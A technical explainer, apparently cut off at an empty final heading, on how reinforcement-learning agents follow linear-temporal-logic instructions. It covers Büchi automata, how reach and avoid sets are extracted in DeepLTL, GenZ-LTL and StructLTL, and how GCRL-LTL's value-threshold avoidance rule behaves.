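# Reach-avoid sequences for goal-conditioned agents that follow temporal-logic instructions

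## Temporal-logic instructions and the agents that follow them

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on sequences of states. An LTL formula can require that something eventually happens, or that one thing stays false until another becomes true. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Researchers now also use it to write instructions for agents in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. These instructions often require the agent to reach one thing and avoid another until then.

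A reach-avoid sequence gives the agent both the reach and avoid parts of an instruction. A program translates the formula into an ordered list of steps, each pairing a reach set with an avoid set, and passes them to a policy that has never received the formula. *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Qiu, Mao and Zhu, NeurIPS 2023) presented GCRL-LTL, an early method of this kind. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trained a policy on whole sequences of steps. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) returned to single steps with GenZ-LTL, and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduced StructLTL, which describes each step with compact Boolean formulas. An avoid clause passes through several stages between the formula and the agent's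 movements, and the main question is whether it still constrains the agent after each stage.

Natural language is an intuitive way to instruct an agent, but Jackermeier and Abate note in their conference talk on DeepLTL that it is ambiguous and that it is hard to assess whether the agent has complied. A formula is precise, and a program can check it, though their slides also list "difficult to formulate" as a drawback, with a question mark. Formulas can also make training more practical. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) generated training instructions automatically from a space of more than 970 million avoidance tasks and computed the rewards from the formulas, so nobody had to write a reward function for each task.

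### States, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Running it produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, whose discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . Training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected discounted return.

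Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. Vaezipoor and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.94 in a small grid world and to 0.998 in a robot simulation. A reward of 1 is therefore worth about 0.54 at the start if it arrives after 10 moves in the grid, and roughly the same if it arrives after 300 steps in the simulation.

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under a given policy. In practice, a neural network learns to estimate it during training. If the only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal, V is high in states from which the policy reaches the goal quickly and reliably and low elsewhere, so it also indicates how hard the goal is to reach from each state.

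A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as input along with the state s, and its value function is V(s, g). One network can then serve many goals. Qiu and colleagues trained such a policy to drive a robot to a zone of whichever colour they specified. They rewarded the robot only if it had achieved the goal by the end of the episode, regardless of what it crossed on the way.

### What the formulas mean

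An atomic proposition is a basic statement about a state that is either true or false, such as "the agent is in a blue zone". An assignment is the set of atomic propositions true at one moment; all others are false. The labelling function maps each environment state to its assignment. It returns the empty set when the agent is on bare ground and {blue} when the agent is in a blue zone. Four zone colours give 2⁴ = 16 conceivable assignments, but only five occur if the zones do not overlap.

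These methods take the labelling function as given. Vaezipoor and colleagues compare it to a collection of event detectors and leave open how an agent should behave when the detectors are noisy. This limits any avoid clause, because "avoid blue" covers only what the labelling function marks as blue.

LTL formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) and with temporal operators. The most important operator here is U ("until"). The formula φ U ψ holds on a sequence of assignments if ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before it. So ¬blue U yellow, an example from Jackermeier and Abate, is true of exactly those trajectories that reach yellow without touching blue first. A trajectory that never reaches yellow does not satisfy the formula, even if it always avoids blue, but blue is allowed once yellow has been reached.

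F φ ("eventually") is shorthand for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, meaning that φ never fails. X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the following time step. The order of nested operators matters. F G green means that from some moment on, the robot stays in green. G F green means that at every moment a visit to green is still to come, so the robot must keep returning to green but may leave between visits. The formula G F blue ∧ G F green ∧ G ¬yellow therefore requires the robot to keep visiting both blue and green forever without entering yellow.

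The ban on blue in ¬blue U yellow ends when the robot reaches yellow, while the ban on yellow in G ¬yellow is permanent. One ban can also replace another during a task. Qiu and colleagues give an instruction that, with the colours written out, is ¬black U (white ∧ (¬yellow U red)). The agent must reach white while avoiding black, then reach red while avoiding yellow. Some obligations depend on what the agent does. In the running example from Jackermeier and Abate's talk, the agent must reach purple while avoiding yellow, and if it ever visits green, it must go to blue at some later point. The formula for this is (¬yellow U purple) ∧ G(green → F blue).

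LTL describes infinite sequences, but real episodes end. A finite episode is still enough to satisfy some formulas. For example, a robot that reaches yellow without touching blue has satisfied ¬blue U yellow, whatever it does next. A single step in yellow violates G ¬yellow, but no finite episode can show that the formula is satisfied. For F G green, a finite episode can show neither satisfaction nor violation.

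### Büchi automata as progress trackers

A program that follows a formula must track the agent's progress, and a Büchi automaton can do this. It is a finite-state machine with one initial state and some accepting states. At each time step, it reads one assignment and updates its state. It accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Standard algorithms convert any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula.

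For ¬blue U yellow three states are enough: "waiting", where the automaton starts, "done", which is accepting, and "failed".

| Current state | Yellow is true | Blue is true, yellow is not | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | done | failed | waiting |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

If a robot crosses bare ground, passes through green and enters yellow, the automaton moves from "waiting" to "done". The automaton then stays there forever, which counts as visiting an accepting state infinitely often. If the robot touches blue first, the automaton moves to "failed", and no later assignment can move it to another state. Guo and colleagues build their method on the fact that a trajectory can no longer satisfy the formula once the forbidden event has come first. If the robot stays on bare ground until time runs out, the automaton remains in "waiting",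 and the robot has neither satisfied nor violated the instruction.

The automaton's state also serves as memory. A robot standing in blue may have already succeeded or just failed, and its position alone does not show which. The environment state and automaton state together distinguish the two cases, so a policy that receives both needs no other record of the past.

F G green needs an extra mechanism, because no single observation shows that the robot will stay in green from then on. Jackermeier and Abate use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which have jump transitions that consume no assignment, and the agent chooses when to take one. After the jump, the automaton accepts only if green holds at every step. If the robot then leaves green, that run of the automaton can no longer accept, but the formula is not yet violated, because the robot could still return to green and stay there.

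Giving an agent a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state of the automaton can lead it to choose an action that is less likely to satisfy the instruction. Jackermeier and Abate reproduce a small example, adapted from earlier work. One action always leads into a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Another leads to a permanent dead end with probability 0.01, and otherwise into a loop that visits an accepting state at every step. With γ = 0.998, the safe action is worth about 250 and the risky one 495, so maximising the discounted return means accepting a 1 per cent chance of failing the instruction. The known remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only to visits to accepting states and not to the steps between them. Jackermeier and Abate nevertheless discount every step because they want agents that finish quickly, and they acknowledge that the result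 may not have the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

### The test environments

Most of the experiments take place in two environments that Vaezipoor and colleagues used for LTL2Action. LetterWorld is a 7×7 grid with 12 letters as its atomic propositions. Each letter appears twice in random positions, so letters fill 24 of the 49 squares and the agent can reach any of them in more than one way. The agent observes the whole grid, centred on itself, and moves up, down, left or right. Jackermeier and Abate describe the grid as wrapping around, so an agent that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite one. Every square is therefore at most six moves away, and an episode lasts at most 75 moves.

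ZoneEnv, a harder environment, is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours, and the colours are the atomic propositions. A simulated point robot steers and accelerates forwards or backwards. It senses the zones by lidar, which measures distance in many directions, and its own motion by other sensors. Each episode starts with the zones and robot in new random positions and lasts at most 1,000 steps. The details vary between papers. Qiu and colleagues use yellow, white, red and jet-black zones, while Guo and colleagues use blue, green, magenta and yellow. In Jackermeier and Abate's version, touching a wall brings a penalty and ends the episode, so an agent can fail for a reason unrelated to the formula.

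FlatWorld is a two-dimensional world whose coloured regions overlap, so several propositions can be true at once. Guo and colleagues left it out of their tests because its layout never changes and the agent observes only its own coordinates.

Newer work has added harder settings. Jackermeier and colleagues altered ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one, and built a warehouse in which an agent carries crates and vases between regions. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) applies reach-avoid sequences to robot arms, four-legged robots and groups of drones. In one task, an arm must move a cube back and forth between two positions indefinitely without ever carrying it to two others.

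### Planner and worker

The methods use two components, a planner and a worker. The planner is a program that tracks the automaton's current state and selects the condition that would move it towards acceptance, often using a learned value function. The worker is a goal-conditioned policy that receives the current condition and its observations and outputs an action. It does not receive the formula or the automaton. When the automaton changes state, the planner passes the worker a new condition. The interface is the information that the planner passes to the worker.

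Methods differ in how much of the instruction they pass to the agent. The DeepLTL project page gives the example "reach goal A while avoiding region B, and subsequently stay in region C", which Jackermeier and Abate pass as one sequence. Guo and colleagues pass a single reach-avoid subgoal, which consists of one assignment to reach and a set of assignments to avoid.

The split helps because the worker only has to learn to satisfy conditions. New formulas rearrange conditions of a familiar kind, so the agent can attempt them zero-shot, with no further training. LTL2Action instead feeds the entire formula into the policy network. After each step it rewrites the formula to leave only what remains to be done, so an avoid clause stays in the input for as long as it applies. The drawbacks, as Jackermeier and colleagues point out, are that the network has to learn what the temporal operators mean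 and that the method does not support infinite-horizon tasks.

A narrow interface can also leave the agent without information it needs. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a toy grid with two rooms, one holding a blue and a red square and the other a blue and a green square, whose doors lock behind the agent. The task is either blue then red or blue then green, with equal probability. An agent that receives only "blue" as its first goal can't tell which room to enter, and it solved half the tasks. Their own agent, which receives the whole formula, solved them consistently. An agent that pursues its current subgoal without regard to later ones is called myopic.

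A different problem arises if the interface drops the avoid set: the worker may enter zones that the instruction forbids. Suppose the instruction is ¬blue U yellow, and a blue zone lies between the robot and the nearest yellow one, so that the straight route takes 100 steps and the detour takes 150. The planner passes only "yellow". At γ = 0.998, a reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.82 on the straight route and 0.74 on the detour, so a worker trained well on the goal "yellow" drives straight through blue. The planner cannot prevent this by monitoring the automaton, because the labelling function returns the empty set until the robot reaches the blue zone, and by the time it returns {blue} the automaton is in "failed". The worker has the lidar, but it has no input that distinguishes a blue zone it must avoid from a harmless one.

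The fault would not show in every episode, because ZoneEnv shuffles its layout each time and the worker satisfies the formula by luck whenever no blue zone lies in its way. Passing the worker "reach yellow, avoid blue" supplies the missing information, but it will detour around blue only if its training, or the way the planner uses it, penalizes routes that enter an avoid set.

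## Extracting reach sets and avoid sets from a formula

The worker relies on the planner to derive the correct avoid set from the formula and pass it on. DeepLTL converts the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, searches the automaton for paths that lead to acceptance, and extracts a reach set and an avoid set from each step of a path. This stage involves no learning, and the sets depend only on the automaton and the atomic propositions, so small cases can be worked out on paper.

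Jackermeier and Abate's released code does this conversion with Rabinizer 4, an existing program that translates LTL formulas into automata of this type. StructLTL also uses it.

### Searching for paths to acceptance

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, so a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often must eventually go around a cycle that contains one. Jackermeier and Abate call such a cycle an accepting cycle, and their search lists the ways to reach one from the automaton's current state.

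The search is depth-first. It keeps a list of the states on the current branch and the position of the latest accepting state on that list. At each state, it tries every assignment and any jump transitions. If a transition leads to a state that is not on the list, the search continues from there. If the state is already on the list, the transition closes a cycle. When that state is at or before the latest accepting state on the list, the cycle contains the accepting state and the search records the path. Otherwise, it drops the branch.

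In the three-state automaton for ¬blue U yellow, the search records the path from "waiting" to "done" and drops the branch to "failed", whose loop contains no accepting state. Any task that an agent can complete in finite time ends in a one-state cycle like the one at "done". A task such as G F blue ∧ G F green has a longer cycle, which the agent must repeat forever. The program cuts off the resulting infinite sequence after a fixed number of repetitions.

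### The definitions of A⁺ and A⁻

Write the path as q₁, q₂, q₃, … and let δ(q, α) be the state that the automaton enters when it reads assignment α in state q. For step i, Jackermeier and Abate define:

- A⁺ᵢ = the assignments α with δ(qᵢ, α) = qᵢ₊₁
- A⁻ᵢ = the assignments α for which δ(qᵢ, α) is neither qᵢ nor qᵢ₊₁

The reach set A⁺ contains the assignments that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and the avoid set A⁻ contains those that move it to any state other than the current or next one. All remaining assignments leave the automaton where it is, so the agent may produce them freely before it produces one in A⁺.

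For ¬blue U yellow in ZoneEnv, where zones do not overlap, A⁺ is {{yellow}} and A⁻ is {{blue}}. Bare ground and the other two colours are neutral. If all four colours could overlap, A⁺ would hold the eight assignments that contain yellow, and A⁻ the four that contain blue without yellow. An agent that first enters blue at the same moment as yellow would satisfy the formula, because blue must be false only before yellow becomes true.

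The members of reach and avoid sets are whole assignments, not single propositions, which is why the sets are written with double brackets. In one of Jackermeier and Abate's examples, the avoid set is {{b, d}}. This forbids only the assignment in which b and d are both true and everything else is false, so an agent may still enter b alone. To forbid b entirely, the avoid set must list every assignment that contains b.

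This definition preserves permanent bans. If a task includes the conjunct G ¬c, no continuation satisfies the formula once c has been true, so c leads from every state where success is still possible to one where it is not. That state is neither the current one nor the next one on the path, so every assignment containing c is in A⁻ at every step. For example, one of Jackermeier and Abate's ZoneEnv tasks is to keep visiting blue, green and yellow forever without entering magenta, and {magenta} is in each avoid set of each path for it. The ban also continues after the rest of the task is done. The path for F a ∧ G ¬c ends in a state that loops on every assignment without c, so the last step repeats forever with c still in its avoid set.

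### Jump transitions and staying in place

In the automaton for F G a, the initial state loops on every assignment, and an ε-transition (a jump) leads from it to an accepting state that loops only while a is true. The search treats the jump like any other transition, so the first reach set in the resulting sequence is {ε}. At every later step, A⁺ contains the assignments that include a, and A⁻ contains all the others. For F G green in ZoneEnv, staying in green after the jump therefore means reaching green and avoiding everything else at each time step. The avoid set includes the empty assignment, so moving onto bare ground is a violation, just as entering blue is.

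Jackermeier and Abate let the policy choose when to jump. In a grid world, they add ε to the list of moves, and with continuous controls, the policy learns a probability of choosing ε. The program permits the jump only if the current assignment is not in the next step's avoid set, because otherwise the run would fail immediately. For example, a robot on bare ground cannot jump to a step that requires it to stay in green.

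In tests of F G blue, with episodes of at most 1,000 time steps, DeepLTL's robot stayed in blue for an average of 563 steps after its jump, compared with 266 for GCRL-LTL's. GCRL-LTL has no jump action, so Jackermeier and Abate counted from its robot's first entry into the zone, which puts a robot that overshoots and comes back at a disadvantage. For F G magenta ∧ G ¬yellow, which also bans yellow permanently, the averages were 588 for DeepLTL and 407 for GCRL-LTL.

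The definition of A⁻ also has an odd consequence when a path includes a jump. Jackermeier and Abate illustrate their automata with (F G a) ∨ F b, which an agent can satisfy either by staying in a forever or by reaching b once. On the path that jumps towards "stay in a", b leads to a different state, so the avoid set of the first step contains every assignment with b in it, even though reaching b would immediately satisfy the whole formula.

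### A worked example with nested untils

The formula φ = ¬b U (a ∧ (¬d U c)) shows how much an avoid set can differ from what the formula forbids. It looks like an instruction to reach a while avoiding b, then reach c while avoiding d. We assume, as in LetterWorld, that each cell holds at most one letter.

An "until" formula holds now if its right-hand side is true now, or if its left-hand side is true now and the whole formula holds from the next moment. When the agent reads a for the first time, this a can be the one that φ requires, which leaves ¬d U c to do, or an ordinary cell on the way to a later a, which leaves φ itself. φ allows either, so the remaining task is φ ∨ (¬d U c). Working through every letter in the same way gives five states.

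| State | Remaining task | a | b | c | d | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | φ | either | failed | start | start | start |
| either | φ ∨ (¬d U c) | either | last | done | start | either |
| last | ¬d U c | last | last | done | failed | last |
| done | nothing | done | done | done | done | done |
| failed | impossible | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The row for "either" is the important one. Letter d rules out ¬d U c but not φ, so the automaton returns to "start". φ bans b until the right a has occurred, so letter b rules out φ but not ¬d U c, and the automaton moves to "last". Letter c completes the task.

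The count of five is consistent with the four or five states that Jackermeier and Abate list for their random reach/avoid tasks, which include formulas of this shape. Readers can compare the transitions using Spot's *ltl2tgba*, a command-line translator from LTL to automata with options for deterministic output and for marking states, rather than transitions, as accepting. The formula does not include the one-letter rule, so only the transitions for single letters and for the empty assignment are relevant.

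From "start", the search finds two paths to "done":

- start, either, done: reach a while avoiding b, then reach c while avoiding b and d.
- start, either, last, done: reach a while avoiding b, then reach b while avoiding c and d, then reach c while avoiding d.

The search also tries letter d in "either", which leads back to "start", a state already on the branch. It drops the branch because the cycle contains no accepting state. This is reasonable in a search for routes, since going round the cycle forever never satisfies the formula. But an agent can go round once and then leave, and no recorded path covers that case.

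The word a, d, a, c satisfies φ, because the second a is followed by c with no d between them and b never occurs. The automaton goes from "start" to "either", back to "start", to "either" again and then to "done". But on the direct path, the avoid set after the first a is {{b}, {d}}, which the agent violates at the second letter. The word a, b, c also satisfies φ and violates that avoid set. The longer path is odder, because an agent following it must look for b and avoid c, even though c would finish the task.

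Obeying a reach-avoid sequence exactly is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for satisfying the formula. If the agent meets each reach set before the corresponding avoid set, the automaton follows the path into an accepting cycle, and an agent that keeps repeating the cycle satisfies the instruction. The English paraphrase "reach a while avoiding b, then reach c while avoiding d" is stricter than φ, as is the corresponding paraphrase of ¬black U (white ∧ (¬yellow U red)), an instruction that Qiu and colleagues use. Under that instruction, a robot that enters yellow after white can still succeed if it returns to a white zone without having entered black and then reaches red without entering yellow again.

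### Deviations and violations

An avoid set can thus contain two kinds of event. A violation takes the automaton to a state from which no accepting cycle is reachable, so the formula can no longer be satisfied. A deviation takes the automaton off the chosen path, but the formula can still be satisfied. Letter b is a violation in "start", while b and d are both deviations in "either". A simple graph search of the automaton can separate the two kinds by finding the states that cannot reach an accepting cycle. The pair (A⁺, A⁻) does not keep this distinction, because A⁻ lists both kinds together.

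A deviation can still make the task harder. After *d*, the agent has to find *a* again. After *b*, it no longer needs *a*, but *d* would now make it fail. The words *a, b, d* and *a, d, b* both fail, although neither *b* nor *d* alone would have caused failure after *a*.

A rough calculation shows how much stricter the direct sequence is than the formula. Suppose an agent in "either" wanders at random, so each of the four letters is equally likely to come next. It meets c before b or d with probability 1/3, and it obeys the direct sequence only in this case. If it meets b first, it still satisfies the formula half the time. If it meets d first, it returns to "start", where it finds a before b half the time and goes back to "either". The probability of satisfying φ from "either" is therefore P = 1/3 + 1/6 + P/6, which gives P = 3/5. Four ninths of this agent's successes breach the avoid set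 of the direct path.

Formulas that prohibit nothing also produce avoid sets. For example, F a ∧ F b is satisfied by visiting both letters in either order. On the path that visits a first, letter b leads to a state other than the intended one, so the first step is "reach a, avoid b". An agent that crosses b on its way to a violates this avoid set, even though it has completed half the task.

In other formulas, the avoid set contains exactly what the formula prohibits. Jackermeier and Abate's ZoneEnv tasks include ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)), which bans green throughout. Green rules out both halves of the remaining task, so the avoid set in the middle state is {{green}}, and entering green there violates the formula. The avoid set also includes deviations when a ban changes from one step to the next or when the formula leaves the agent a choice.

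Leaving green after the jump in F G green is also a deviation, since the robot can still satisfy the formula. But no transition leads back to the state before the jump, so the run the program is tracking cannot recover.

Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every other state was too restrictive in practice, and they trim A⁻ at run time using the value function. For StructLTL, Jackermeier and colleagues instead changed the extraction so that the avoid condition covers only states from which success is impossible and earlier states on the current path, because returning to an earlier state undoes progress. On the path start → either → done, this permits b at the second step but still forbids d. StructLTL also repeats the search whenever the automaton changes state. Once the agent has found a, the new path begins at "either" and has no earlier states. If the program follows the rule as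 written, d is therefore no longer forbidden when the agent begins the second step.

### Definition and search in GenZ-LTL

GenZ-LTL gives the agent one step at a time, and Guo and colleagues define that step differently. An assignment belongs to the reach side if it leads from the current state to another state that directly follows it on some accepting run. A loop on the same state counts only if that state is accepting. An assignment belongs to the avoid side if it leads to another state that does not directly follow the current one on any accepting run. In a deterministic automaton, the avoid side contains exactly the violations, which fits their premise that a violation rules out success.

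In the state "either", the avoid set is empty under the definition. Although d sends the agent from "either" back to "start", the accepting run start, either, start, either, done contains that move. Taken literally, the definition therefore puts d in the reach set.

Guo and colleagues instead compute the sets by running a depth-first search from the current state for lassos. A lasso is a path followed by a cycle that contains an accepting state. The avoid set contains the assignments that lead to a different state that is on none of these lassos. From "either", the search finds one lasso that goes directly to "done" and another that goes through "last". If the search, like DeepLTL's, never revisits a state on its current branch, it finds none through "start", because the only way onward from "start" leads back to "either". In that case, d goes into the avoid set and b does not.

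So the definition and the search differ on d. Under the definition, a breach makes the formula unsatisfiable, but the sequence a, d, a, c shows that under the search it need not. The two give the same result for ¬a U b, the formula Guo and colleagues use to illustrate the point, because a leads straight to failure. They differ on some of the formulas in the same paper's tests, such as ¬(blue ∨ yellow) U (green ∧ (¬(blue ∨ magenta) U yellow)). After green, the search puts both blue and magenta in the avoid set, although entering blue makes the formula unsatisfiable and entering magenta only sends the automaton back to the start.

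The table collects what each rule gives for the worked example once the agent has found a.

| Rule applied in "either" | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL, direct path | c | b, d |
| DeepLTL, path through "last" | b | c, d |
| GenZ-LTL, definition | b, c or d | nothing |
| GenZ-LTL, search without revisits | b or c | d |
| StructLTL, direct path found from "start" | c | d |
| StructLTL, direct path found from "either" | c | nothing |

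Every rule here includes a permanently banned proposition in the avoid sets. Adding G ¬e to φ makes e lead to failure from every live state, so all six rows gain e in the avoid column.

### The cost of the translation

With |AP| atomic propositions there are up to 2^|AP| assignments, and the search tries each one in every state. LetterWorld's 12 letters give 4,096 conceivable assignments, but only 13 can occur because each cell holds at most one letter. When several propositions can be true at once, the reach and avoid sets also grow long. Guo and colleagues describe a plain encoding of one reach-avoid subgoal that needs |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, or 20 bits for four colours and 4,108 for 12 letters.

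StructLTL replaces the lists with short Boolean formulas. In an example with four propositions that can hold in any combination, the reach set {{a}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}} can be written as a ∧ ¬c. StructLTL finds such formulas with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying digital circuits. The algorithm also takes a list of the assignments that can occur, which Jackermeier and colleagues assume is known. If a reach formula contains an "or", StructLTL makes a separate sequence for each alternative and uses the value function to choose between them.

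The number of paths can grow much faster than the number of states. Jackermeier and Abate's task F (blue ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F magenta has an automaton with eight states, and the three visits can come in six orders, each of which is a path. A task with ten visits in any order would need 1,024 states and allow over 3.6 million orders.

The hardest limit is the size of the automaton, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the formula's length n. Leaving constants aside, it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 4.3 billion for n = 5. Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that building the automaton is infeasible for some formulas, and the method cannot be used on them.

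Most formulas that people write are far from the worst case. To test a large one, Jackermeier and Abate composed a LetterWorld instruction with 11 different letters and several layers of nested untils, whose automaton has 656 states. DeepLTL satisfied it in 98 per cent of episodes, averaged over five training runs. The policy receives only one sequence at a time, not the whole automaton. The formula contains an "or" between two long subtasks, which gives the planner alternatives. The result is therefore better evidence that the search can handle large automata than that the agent obeys avoid clauses.

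A comparison on mid-sized automata supports the same conclusion. RAD-embeddings, a method that gives the policy a learned encoding of the whole automaton, did about as well as DeepLTL on ZoneEnv tasks with four to eight states. On two tasks with 15 and 19 states, RAD-embeddings succeeded in 65 and 66 per cent of episodes, while DeepLTL succeeded in 92 and 94 per cent.

A task can be hard even when its automaton is small. To satisfy ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), the agent must reach f without touching any of five letters and visit g afterwards. The five letters occupy ten of the 49 squares, and DeepLTL's success rate was 82 per cent. Jackermeier and Abate conclude that the difficulty of a formula depends mainly on how the environment behaves.

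## Avoiding zones with a value function trained only to reach them

GCRL-LTL, the earliest of the main methods, extracts avoid conditions from the formula but does not pass them to its policy. Qiu and colleagues trained the policy to reach one proposition at a time, with no penalty for crossing others. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite that reimplements six LTL methods, accordingly lists GCRL-LTL's input as a "proposition subgoal" and DeepLTL's as a reach-avoid sequence. GCRL-LTL enforces avoidance only at run time, through a rule that reuses the value function.

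The forbidden propositions come from the labels on the automaton's self-loops, which give the conditions for staying in each state. In the automaton that Qiu and colleagues draw for ¬black U (white ∧ (¬yellow U red)), the loop before white is labelled ¬black and the loop after it is labelled ¬yellow, which matches the English paraphrase of the instruction. DeepLTL's direct path for a formula of this shape would also forbid black in the second step. The difference arises because Qiu and colleagues' automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that one assignment can lead to several states. On one of its runs, the current visit to white counts as the one that ends the requirement to avoid black, so black no longer needs to be tracked.

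### The avoidance rule

The rule uses V(s, g) and a related function, Q(s, g, a). Q is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a now and then follows the policy towards g. At every time step, the program does the following:

1. It computes V(s, g) for each forbidden proposition g and selects the one with the highest value.
2. If that value is below a threshold σ, it ignores the avoid condition and takes the action with the highest Q for the goal.
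3. Otherwise, it excludes the action with the highest Q for the forbidden proposition, which is the action that leads there most directly.
4. It picks the best remaining action for the goal. In a grid world, the agent takes this action.
5. In a continuous environment, it also finds the action with the lowest Q for the forbidden proposition, which leads away from it, and adds this to the action from step 4.

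Suppose the instruction is ¬blue U yellow, and the robot has a blue zone 40 steps to its right and a yellow zone beyond it. V(s, blue) is about 0.92, above the paper's ZoneEnv threshold of 0.85. The program excludes "right", picks "up" or "down" as the best remaining way to yellow, and adds "left". The robot backs away at an angle until V(s, blue) drops below 0.85, then turns right again. Repeating this should take it around the blue zone in a zigzag.

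Comparing actions is easy in LetterWorld, which has only four moves. The ZoneEnv robot can combine any acceleration with any steering, so there is no finite list of actions to compare. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained four movement skills beforehand (up, down, left and right). Each skill is a small policy trained for half a million steps, and its reward is the robot's speed in the desired direction minus 0.05 times its sideways speed. The goal-conditioned policy chooses among these four skills. They gave LTL2Action the same skills in the experiments to keep the comparison fair.

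Q has the least data on the action that leads away from a zone. In ZoneEnv and LetterWorld, Q(s, blue, a) is trained only on actions the policy took while trying to reach blue, and a well-trained policy rarely moves directly away from its goal. The estimate for moving away therefore depends largely on exploration during training.

### What the threshold means in steps

A threshold on V is easier to understand as a distance, but the conversion depends on the reward, which the paper defines in two ways. In the main text, the robot gets a reward of 1 only if it is in the goal zone at the final step of the episode. The reward would then always arrive at the same time, so V would not depend on the distance to the zone as long as the robot could get there in time. In a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.998, V could be at most 0.14 at the start and could exceed 0.85 only in the last 81 steps.

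In the appendix on training, the reward is 1 when the robot satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. If the episode ends on arrival, V is close to 1 near the zone and falls with distance. The avoidance rule makes sense only with this reward, which also fits Qiu and colleagues' advice to set the threshold just below 1.

A policy that always reaches the goal after k steps then has V = γᵏ, so a threshold σ corresponds to a distance of ln σ / ln γ steps. At γ = 0.998, this is about 81 steps for a threshold of 0.85 and 53 steps for 0.9. In LetterWorld, where γ is 0.94, a threshold of 0.92 corresponds to 1.3 moves, so the rule acts only when the forbidden letter is on a neighbouring square. If the code does not discount the reward for the first move, all these distances are one step longer.

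Qiu and colleagues tested six thresholds on avoidance tasks, with 1,000 episodes for each result. The formula above gives the distances in the table.

| Threshold | Distance in ZoneEnv (steps) | Success in ZoneEnv | Distance in LetterWorld (moves) | Success in LetterWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 111 | 91.2% | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| 0.85 | 81 | 95.8% | 2.6 | 78.8% |
| 0.87 | 70 | 94.1% | 2.3 | 81.2% |
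| 0.90 | 53 | 93.2% | 1.7 | 80.4% |
| 0.92 | 42 | 90.2% | 1.3 | 84.5% |
| 0.95 | 26 | 87.8% | 0.8 | 82.0% |

The best ZoneEnv threshold makes the robot react to zones from far away. For comparison, when Jackermeier and Abate reran GCRL-LTL, its robot took an average of 137 steps to complete a task that it could satisfy by going straight to yellow. Success falls when the robot reacts only at a short distance, perhaps because it needs room to slow down and turn.

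A grid agent can stop next to a forbidden letter, so it doesn't need such a margin. At a threshold of 0.80, the rule applies when the letter is within three moves. With two copies of the letter placed at random on a grid that wraps around, at least one is within three moves about three quarters of the time, but within one move only 16 per cent of the time. The rule therefore excludes many harmless moves at this threshold, which probably explains much of the drop to 63.5 per cent.

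Jackermeier and Abate used thresholds of 0.9 in ZoneEnv and 0.92 in LetterWorld and FlatWorld for their reruns. The original ablation suggests that 0.9 is slightly worse than 0.85 for ZoneEnv, by 2.6 percentage points, although the best value may differ in their version of the environment.

### The difference between easy to enter and likely to enter

V(s, blue) measures how quickly and reliably the robot could enter blue if it tried. To obey an avoid clause, the program must instead determine whether the robot will enter blue on its present course.

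These can differ when the goal lies in front of the forbidden zone. Suppose yellow is 20 steps ahead of the robot and blue is 60 steps ahead in the same direction. If the robot goes straight on, it satisfies ¬blue U yellow well before it could touch blue. But V(s, blue) is about 0.89, so with a threshold of 0.85 the program excludes the action that leads straight to yellow and adds one that leads back. With a threshold of 0.9, the same thing happens about eight steps later, when the robot is still about 12 steps short of yellow.

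The rule can also fail to act when it should. If the policy succeeds in only 80 per cent of its attempts to reach blue from some position, V(s, blue) is at most 0.8 there, and the rule does not act if the threshold is 0.85. The robot can still cross blue by accident on its way to yellow. Jackermeier and Abate suggest that when an environment has many propositions, some training runs produce a policy that cannot reliably reach all of them. In GCRL-LTL, the rule cannot reliably avoid a proposition that the policy has not learned to reach.

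In GenZ-LTL, Guo and colleagues train a separate function, V_h, to estimate the worst breach of the avoid condition under the policy the agent is following.

GCRL-LTL's rule also responds to only one forbidden proposition at a time, and excludes only one action. This can cause a violation in LetterWorld even when the instruction forbids a single letter, because each letter appears twice. If one copy is above the agent and the other is to its right, the program excludes only one of those two moves, and the other may be the best remaining move towards the goal. In ZoneEnv, the action that leads away from blue ignores other forbidden colours. If red is also forbidden, the robot may back away from blue towards red until V(s, red) exceeds V(s, blue), and then reverse.

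### A planner that leaves out the avoid conditions

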